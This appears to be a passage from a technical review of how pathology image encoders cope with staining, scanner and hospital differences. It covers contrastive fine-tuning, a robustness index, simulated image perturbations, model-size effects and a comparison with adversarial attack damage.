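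Fine-tuning the encoder itself raises the index much further. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) uses a public dataset in which researchers stained neighbouring slices of the same tissue block with 13 protocols and scanned each slice on seven scanners. In each training step, the encoder processes tiles from 900 places in the tissue under two combinations of stain and scanner. It must match a tile from the first combination to the tile from the same place among the 900 from the second. All 900 candidates share one stain and one scanner, so only the tissue distinguishes the correct match.

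The seven encoders' average index scores rose from 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. The researchers also used the index to decide when to stop training, which makes this gain look somewhat larger than it is. The other tests are more independent. Performance on 38 slide-classification tasks improved slightly for all seven encoders. On one collection of tiles from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), however, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by 5 percentage points on average. In TCGA, the cancer type can often be predicted from the hospital, so scores may have fallen because the encoders lost this shortcut or because they lost useful biological information. The paper says that its experiments cannot distinguish these explanations. The researchers also did not train heads on data in which hospital and disease are correlated, so the paper gives no direct evidence that a higher index prevents the errors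 such a correlation can cause.

Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv fine-tuned ten encoders and raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87. Afterwards, the groups in Phikon-v2's Camelyon embeddings matched the diagnosis (0.67) and no longer matched the hospital (0.01), although the training had included none of the five hospitals. The older Phikon improved much less and scored only 0.244 on Camelyon. According to *Contrastive fine-tuning*, Waiv had not described its training method by September 2026, so other researchers cannot reproduce it.

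### Eleven simulated changes

Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, instead changed the images themselves. They trained linear probes on twelve frozen pathology encoders and two ResNets to recognise tumours in four datasets, then applied eleven kinds of change to the images, including noise, JPEG compression, different staining, blur and rotation. For each tile, they searched within a budget for the setting that raised the probe's loss most. For rotation, they tried angles up to a limit and kept the worst. The changes are therefore closer to task-level attacks than to common perturbations.

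Their score is the probe's AUC for telling tumour tiles from normal ones, averaged over all perturbation budgets. Pixel changes such as noise and compression lowered the score to between about 0.4 and 0.6, and staining changes lowered it to between 0.6 and 0.75. Blur and geometric changes had less effect and left it between 0.8 and 1.0.

A high score under simulated staining does not rule out a strong hospital signature. EXAONEPath and Phikon-v2 were among the encoders that did best on that test, yet in de Jong and colleagues' data a linear classifier identified the medical centre from their embeddings with 98.7% accuracy for EXAONEPath and 99.3% for Phikon-v2. These results are compatible because a probe can still separate tumour from normal tissue when the staining changes, even if every tile's nearest neighbours come from its own hospital.

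Yajnik and colleagues also found that robustness improved little beyond about 300 to 600 million parameters. The correlation between parameter count and robustness was between 0.15 and 0.55, depending on the dataset. With 14 models, even 0.55 has a confidence interval from about 0 to 0.8, so a moderate benefit from size is still possible. In a second test, they grouped each dataset's tiles by their embeddings and kept whole groups out of training, to imitate a move to an unfamiliar hospital. Performance again levelled off and seemed to decline slightly above 600 million parameters, but the confidence interval for the decline extends to zero.

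By contrast, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that Kömen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between the robustness index and the amount of training data. Models with more parameters are often trained on more data, but the two need not have the same effect. Grisi and colleagues tested two encoders from the same developer on Camelyon. Hibou-L, with 307 million parameters, had a median margin of −0.44, compared with −0.09 for Hibou-B, with 86 million.

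### Scanner, stain or patients?

Comparing real hospitals captures combinations of differences that a simulation may miss, such as a thicker slice, a faded dye and a scanner's own image processing on the same slide. However, the comparison does not show which difference caused an error. When the embeddings from two hospitals form separate clouds, the scanner, the stain or the preparation may be the cause. The patients may also differ, in which case part of the separation reflects real biology that an encoder should keep.

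Experiments can separate these causes by changing one at a time. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that even the best models lost 6% to 10% of their accuracy on slides stained at several institutions. It identified the scanner as a dominant cause. Adding a few externally stained slides to the classifier's training data removed much of the loss.

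The dataset with 13 stains and seven scanners suggests the opposite. Before fine-tuning, the seven encoders in *Contrastive fine-tuning* found the matching tile among 256 candidates in 75% to 98% of cases when only the scanner differed, and in 56% to 83% when only the stain differed. This comparison probably understates the encoders' robustness to stain changes, because tiles with different stains come from neighbouring slices and do not contain exactly the same cells.

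Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, note that evaluations rarely trace errors to specific, measurable properties of the stain. They propose simulating staining conditions with known properties and measuring how a model's performance changes. Researchers can then control the staining, but the test's realism depends on how well the simulation reproduces real staining.

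### Hospital signatures and deliberate attacks

Differences in dyes between hospitals are not optimised to push a tile across a classifier's boundary, as adversarial perturbations are. The robustness index compares real tiles with one another, so it does not measure how far or in which direction an optimised change could move a tile. Even if an encoder has a perfect index of 1, an attacker could still need only a small change to get a tile mislabelled.

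Filiot and colleagues measured both the index and the damage from a standard adversarial attack, before and after fine-tuning, which allows a rough check. The table shows five of their ten encoders. Lower attack scores are better.

| Encoder | Robustness index | Damage from attack |
|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.858 → 0.918 | 31.1 → 7.7 |
| Midnight-12k | 0.759 → 0.924 | 35.7 → 23.2 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.811 → 0.917 | 42.1 → 32.4 |
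| Phikon | 0.476 → 0.630 | 32.2 → 24.5 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 → 0.806 | 41.9 → 38.8 |

Fine-tuning reduced the damage for all ten encoders, so training against stain and scanner differences seems to give some protection against this attack. An attack designed for the fine-tuned encoders might do more damage than the standard one did. The index is a poor guide to how much protection an encoder gains. Before fine-tuning, its rank correlation with the damage across the ten encoders was only about −0.2. Phikon-v2's index rose the most, but its attack score hardly fell, while Virchow2's attack score fell by three-quarters although its index rose by only 0.06.
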